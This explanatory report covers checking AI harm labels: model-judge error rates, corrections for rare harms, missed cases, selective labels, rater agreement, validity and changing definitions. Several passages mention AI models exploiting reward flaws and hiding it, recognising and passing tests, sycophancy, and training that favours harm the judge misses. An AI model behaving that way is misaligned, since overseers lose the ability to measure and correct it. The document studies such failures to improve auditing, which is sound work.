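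Checking one harm label against another works only if the two make different mistakes. If both come from the same model judge with slightly different instructions, they may miss the same harmful conversations, and both measured harm rates may fall together. The sycophancy and toxicity tests that Williams and colleagues used were separate from the training signal, but they covered the wrong situations. Before OpenAI launched its GPT-4o update, the expert testers were the more useful independent check, but OpenAI overruled them because they had only an impression and the metrics looked good.

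Reserving a label for testing costs money, and the developer can't use its examples to make the model safer. The label also becomes less reliable as the developer uses it to choose between versions. If a developer trains 20 versions and releases the one with the fewest flags, the choice favours versions whose harm the label misses, much as sampling more replies finds more of a judge's mistakes. Reserving a final set of cases for a single decision slows this decline, but the developer then has to collect a new set for the next decision.

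Auditors can look for problems without relying on any fixed label. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise in which four teams investigated a model that had been trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide that it was doing so. They released a copy of such a model for others to practise on. Such an audit takes far more skilled labour than an automated test, so a developer can't repeat it after every small update.

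A model that follows its grader could also pass a reserved test if it recognises the test as one. Realistic test conversations reduce that risk, and the method of Højmark and colleagues avoids part of it by changing what the model believes about the grader. Both are easiest for the developer, who can retrain copies of the model and has the conversations it was trained on. Williams and colleagues found that model judges could recognise the overt harm in their experiments when shown conversations like those used in training. Outsiders usually have no access to the training conversations, and general-purpose tests did not reproduce the situations in which the chatbot had learned to do harm.

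## Checking the labels: rare events, missed cases and changing definitions

A label kept for testing helps only if the developer knows how often it is wrong. That error rate is hard to measure when harm is rare, because false flags can far outnumber the harmful cases, as they did in Redwood's injury project.

### A judge that is right 99% of the time

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations and 1,000 of them are harmful. A model judge flags 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

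| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The judge labels about 99% of the conversations correctly, but only 8.3% of those it flags are harmful. A judge that never flagged anything would be right slightly more often. Whether so many false flags are acceptable depends on how serious each kind of error is, but the flagged share is a bad estimate of the rate of harm because, at 1.09%, it is about 11 times the true rate.

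Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that this error changes direction as the thing being counted becomes more common. The judge in the example overstates the share of harmful conversations when the true share is below 9.1%, and understates it above that level. Most catastrophe labels cover harms rare enough that a judge like this would overstate how common they are.

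An auditor can correct the flagged share using the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that the judge flags, here 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves unflagged, here 99%. Flags come from both groups, so

flagged share = sensitivity × harm rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − harm rate)

Solving this for the harm rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

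harm rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is 0.00089 ÷ 0.89, or 0.10%, which is correct. But if the auditor believes that specificity is 99.2% instead of 99%, the answer is 0.32%, and at 98.8% it is below zero. People would have to label a great many conversations to tell these values apart. With 10,000 harmless conversations, the 95% confidence interval for specificity is about 0.2 percentage points either way, which covers all three values. To estimate the harm rate to within 0.05 points, the auditor would need about 190,000 harmless conversations.

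Uncertainty about sensitivity matters much less, because Lee and colleagues' formula weights it in proportion to the harm rate. An auditor correcting a count of rare harms should therefore spend most of the labelling budget on harmless conversations. Developers often collect as many examples of harm as they can instead.

The correction has failed in practice for this reason. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model judge to check whether items that language models recommend exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, sets negative estimates to zero. In the example, an auditor who did this after estimating specificity at 98.8% would report no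 harmful conversations when there are 1,000. Publishing the negative number is more informative because it shows that the specificity estimate is too rough to use.

When harm is rare, it often takes less work to have people read a random sample of the flagged conversations. If they read 500 of the 10,890, they should find that about 8.3% are harmful, give or take 2.4 points. That implies between about 640 and 1,160 harmful conversations among all those flagged. The auditor then needs a separate estimate of how many harmful conversations the judge missed.

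### Conversations that the judge missed

In the example, the judge missed 100 harmful conversations out of the 989,110 it left unflagged, or about one in 10,000. If people read 3,000 of the unflagged conversations, chosen at random, there is a 74% chance that they find none of the harmful ones.

When a check finds no cases, the true rate may still be above zero. By the rule of three, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is approximately 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of cases checked. For 3,000 conversations, the limit is 0.1%, about ten times the true rate. At 0.1%, the judge would have missed 989 harmful conversations, and its sensitivity would be 48%. The audit therefore cannot distinguish a judge that catches nine in ten harmful conversations from one that catches fewer than half.

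In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audit real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. Clinicians read 600 conversations chosen at random from 20,000, without seeing the judge's answers, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The judge had flagged all six, along with five others. Its measured sensitivity was therefore 100%, but with only six cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%.

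Ash had offered crisis resources in all six conversations. By the rule of three, it could still have failed to do so in up to 0.5% of conversations, or 100 of the 20,000. In a separate check, clinicians reviewed conversations that the judge had flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had not, and found three failures, all involving self-harm. Stamatis and colleagues report these as 0.38% of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged, but clinicians found no risk in 264 of those 800. The three failures are 3.8% of the 80 conversations in which clinicians confirmed a risk that the classifier had missed.

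An auditor can find more missed cases by searching where they are likely to be, such as among conversations that the judge nearly flagged. Suppose 60 of the 100 missed conversations are among the 20,000 that came closest to a flag. Reading 3,000 of those would uncover about nine harmful ones, while a random audit of the same size would find 0.3 on average. But the targeted audit doesn't cover the other 969,110 unflagged conversations, which contain the remaining 40. A careful auditor samples from both groups and weights the results by the size of each group.

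Near misses are not always the best place to look for failures. Stamatis and colleagues ran their judge four times on every conversation. In the first half of the data, all three failures were in conversations that the judge flagged three or four times. It flagged another 318 conversations only once or twice, and none of them was a failure.

Complaints offer a more independent check. Suppose users complain about 50 conversations that reviewers confirm were harmful, and the judge had flagged 45 of them. Its sensitivity is then about 90%, and the 900 harmful conversations it caught imply a total of 1,000. This assumes that users are no more likely to complain about harm the judge can detect than about harm it misses. But blatant harm probably attracts both complaints and flags, which would make the auditor underestimate how many conversations the judge missed. If the judge had flagged 48 of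 the 50, for example, the estimate would be 38 missed conversations instead of 100.

Complaints have one advantage over near misses, which is that they can reveal a kind of harm that the judge's instructions leave out.

### Outcomes of blocked actions

The outcome of a blocked action is never observed, unlike that of a censored case, which is eventually known. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in 2017. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of bail, where a court can learn whether a defendant would fail to appear for trial only if a judge releases them. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes the same problem at a child maltreatment hotline, where staff see outcomes only for the reports they decide to pursue.

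Suppose an assistant recommends loans for 100 customers whose records look identical, and bank staff review each recommendation. Staff approve 60 of the loans, and three of those customers default. They block the other 40 because those customers sounded desperate on the phone, but nobody recorded this. Half of these 40 would have defaulted.

The developer sees a default rate of 5% for customers with this record. If it assumes the 40 blocked customers are similar, it expects only two defaults among them and may conclude the review is unnecessary. Without the review, the default rate would rise to 23%. The developer's records are consistent with any rate from 3% to 43%, depending on how many of the blocked customers would have defaulted.

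*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out assumptions that allow a precise estimate instead of a range. Cases with the same records must have the same risk whether or not staff blocked them, and every kind of case must have some chance of approval. The phone calls break the first assumption. In 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues reduced the problem for bail decisions by comparing judges who release many defendants with judges who release few. The lenient judges' cases provide outcomes for some of the people a strict judge would detain.

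This comparison does not help if every expert blocks the same cases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that such cases never enter the labelled data, so nobody can measure how accurate people or models are on them. These cases include the most dangerous actions, which a catastrophe filter exists to stop. A developer can let through a small random share of mild, borderline replies to learn how often the filter is wrong. For replies that might get someone killed, it has to use expert forecasts or simulated users instead.

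### How well model judges agree with experts

The checks so far rely on the human label being correct, but experts disagree about subtle harms, which limits how well anyone can test a judge. The agreement scores below again run from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

Agreement can be fairly high when the task is well defined. *VERA-MH* (2026) tests how chatbots handle suicide risk. Clinicians using its scoring rubric had an agreement score of 0.77 with each other, and model judges agreed with clinicians at least as closely. Agreement was this high partly because the developers had narrowed the questions in earlier versions.

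Agreement is lower on harms that depend on tone or context. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, agreement between two experts was 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user but only 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user's view, which is close to what a sycophancy label has to capture. Two model judges scored 0.63 and 0.65 on endorsement against the two experts' average. Averaging removes some of each expert's individual quirks, so these higher figures do not mean that the judges were better than the experts. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians rated concerning chatbot behaviour. The correlation was 0.49 between a clinician and the judge, and 0.41 between two clinicians.

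As with OpenAI's clinicians, raw agreement has to be compared with chance. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of harmful counselling, a judge gave the same verdict as human annotators on 78% to 87% of dialogues, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.33 to 0.39. The judge caught 92% to 95% of the harmful dialogues, but the test had only 100 dialogues in total, far too few to measure specificity as precisely as a rare harm requires.

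An auditor also can't assume that model judges err in a particular direction. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), the validation study for VERA-MH, found that GPT-4o was often too strict. In the most common disagreement, it rated a response as having high potential for harm when a clinician had rated it as best practice. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of how models refuse requests, the judge was too generous. It agreed well with people on whether a reply refused or pointed the user to outside help, but it rated the psychological grounding of replies 0.56 points higher than one human rater did and 0.94 points higher than another.

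A judge can make the same mistake every time, so consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. In the VERA-MH validation, each judge's agreement with itself over five runs was at least 0.92, while agreement between different judges was 0.78.

Some judges are also much better at comparing models than at labelling single replies. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and model ratings of traits. For single replies, the correlation ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, but it was substantially higher when ratings were averaged for each model. A developer might be able to use such a judge to compare two chatbots, but not to choose which deferential replies to train against.

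### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference combines a judge's labels for every conversation with human labels for a small sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a version that in slightly different notation is

estimate = H + λ(F_all − F_sample)

H is the share of the sample that people label harmful. F_all is the share of all conversations that the judge flags, and F_sample is the share of the sample that it flags. The analyst chooses the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's flags are uninformative, λ should be near zero, and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

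Suppose people find sycophancy in 12% of 500 conversations. The judge flags 15% of those conversations but 18% of the full set, which suggests that the sample contains less sycophancy than the full set. With λ = 1, the estimate rises to 15%, and with λ = 0.5 it rises to 13.5%.

This method suits common harms better than rare ones. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no harm. People also need to label the sample without seeing the judge's verdict, as Stamatis and colleagues' clinicians did. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict, which may have made people more likely to agree with it.

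Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it still works if the human-labelled sample contains a different share of harmful cases from the full set. But it requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both. Fiedler examines what happens when a developer measures these rates on one model and reuses them for another.

A harm rate corrected with old estimates of the judge's accuracy can be badly wrong after training, because training tends to favour harm that the judge misses. Suppose an old chatbot manipulates users in 10% of conversations and a new one does so more subtly in 12%. The judge's specificity is 95% for both, but its sensitivity falls from 90% for the old chatbot to 60% for the new one. It flags 13.5% of the old chatbot's conversations and 11.6% of the new one's. If the developer corrects both figures with the old sensitivity, manipulation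 appears to fall from 10% to 7.8%. With a fresh estimate of sensitivity, the developer would get the true rate of 12%.

Fiedler found a reversal like this in real data, where judges labelled whether two models had answered exam questions correctly. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels carry no information. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Applying the judge's error rates from one model's answers to both models produced a confident estimate that favoured the wrong model.

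An overall rate can be close to correct even when individual labels are wrong. In a check of the catalogue judge, 8 false positives offset half of the 16 false negatives, so the overall rate was only four points too low. A developer who trained on those labels would still be training on all 24 errors.

### Whether the label tracks the harm

Correcting a judge only makes it match the human label, which may miss some of the harm. Suppose the human label covers 80% of the harm and the judge detects 90% of what that label covers. The judge then detects 72% of the harm, and removing all of its errors would raise this only to 80%.

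In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) treat this as a problem of validity. They distinguish a construct, such as a patient's need for care, from whatever someone measures in its place. A measurement is reliable if similar cases get similar answers, and valid if it measures the construct. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) observes that people who evaluate AI systems have paid little attention to validity.

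A well-known example is the software used in American healthcare to select patients for extra help with complex health needs, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The manufacturer had trained it to predict each patient's costs, as a proxy for how much care they would need. It worked as a predictor of cost, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs.

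However, at the score that qualified patients for the programme automatically, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Removing this gap in illness would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which the researchers attribute to unequal access to care.

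Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, each with a different label.

| Label | Black patients' share of the highest-risk group |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

All three models predicted costs and illness reasonably well, so a standard accuracy test would have done little to reveal a problem with the choice of label. Doctors could overrule the original software, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a label that combined health and cost, one measure of the bias fell by 84%.

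Jacobs and Wallach describe seven kinds of validity and use this case to illustrate several of them. The table applies all seven to a label that treats long hours of chatbot use as emotional dependence.

| Kind of validity | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the flagged users seem dependent to someone who reads their conversations? |
| Content | Do hours of use cover every part of dependence, such as distress when the service is down? |
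| Convergent | Does the label agree with a questionnaire that researchers have already validated? |
| Discriminant | Does it also flag people who just use the chatbot all day for work? |
| Predictive | Are flagged users more likely to withdraw from friends later? |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers expect, such as flagged users finding it harder to cut down? |
| Consequential | What happens to users if the company acts on the label? |

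Agreement with another measure is reassuring only if that measure is valid. Jacobs and Wallach warn that scores for the risk of reoffending may agree because they all use arrests as a proxy for crime. Agreement with expert judgment has limits too. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance.

### When the definition changes

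A harm can also seem to become more common when people start using its name more broadly. The psychologist Nick Haslam calls this concept creep. It is vertical when a term expands to cover milder cases, and horizontal when it expands to new kinds of case. In the 1970s, for example, bullying meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against someone with less power. The term later expanded vertically to include unintentional and one-off acts, and horizontally to include behaviour online and among adults at work.

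Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that "safety" in AI has expanded in both ways. Engineers traditionally used the word for serious harm to health, property or the environment, but it now also covers emotional well-being, systemic injustice and existential risk. They do not say whether this is progress overall. A broader term can draw attention to overlooked suffering, but it can also trivialise the most severe cases.

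If a developer widens its definition of manipulation in 2026, for example, the immediate problem is that its rates from before and after the change are no longer comparable.

| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations from 2025 | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| Conversations from 2026 | 1.5% | 4.0% |

If the company publishes 2.0% for 2025 and 4.0% for 2026, manipulation seems to have doubled, even though it fell under both definitions. To fill in the other two cells, raters have to label a random sample of the 2025 conversations under the new definition and a sample of the 2026 conversations under the old one.

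This is possible only if the company has kept the old conversations and the old definition. It should give each definition a version number and store that number with every label. If raters have recorded specific signs, as they can for dependence, the company can sometimes apply the new definition to those records directly.

How much old training data to relabel depends on how the definition changed. If the new definition only lowers the severity threshold, every old positive is still positive, and raters can start with the cases that fell just short. If the new definition adds a kind of harm, raters may have to search all the old negatives, because earlier raters had no reason to look for that harm.

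Labels can drift even when the written definition stays the same, because raters change their habits or the company updates its judge. The company can detect this by having a fixed set of conversations labelled again every few months. The conversations have not changed, so any difference in the results must come from the labelling. Jacobs and Wallach call consistency across repeated measurements test–retest reliability. They describe a New York teacher whose official effectiveness score went from 6 to 96 out of 100 in a year, although the teacher could in principle have improved that much.

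### What to disclose

Readers often can't run these checks themselves because the necessary figures are missing. Jafari and colleagues cite a review which found that most major papers on training with human feedback did not report how well their raters agreed. A report on catastrophe labels should disclose at least:

- the definition and its version, including the baseline, severity threshold, labelling unit and outcome window
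- who the raters were, and how often they agreed before anyone resolved their disputes
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity for the current model, with the number of human labels behind each
- the flagged share before and after correction, with confidence intervals
- how many unflagged cases people checked, how they chose them and what they found
- how many actions a filter or a person blocked, and what the developer assumed about their outcomes
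- whether the developer also used the label in training

The table lists the main practices and the errors that a reader should expect from each.

| Practice | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Counting a judge's flags | Overstates rare harms |
| Correcting the count | Swings widely with small errors in specificity, and misleads if the judge's error rates are out of date |
| Auditing unflagged cases at random | Finds nothing and leaves a wide range of possible rates |
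| Auditing near misses | Overlooks harm that the judge does not recognise at all |
| Following up complaints | Misses users who do not notice the harm, and makes the judge look too sensitive |
| Using the outcomes of allowed actions | Makes blocked actions look safer than they were |
| Relying on agreement between judges or experts | Mistakes a shared error for accuracy |
| Labelling a proxy | Misses harm to people for whom the proxy works badly |
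| Comparing rates over time | Mistakes a new definition for a change in harm |
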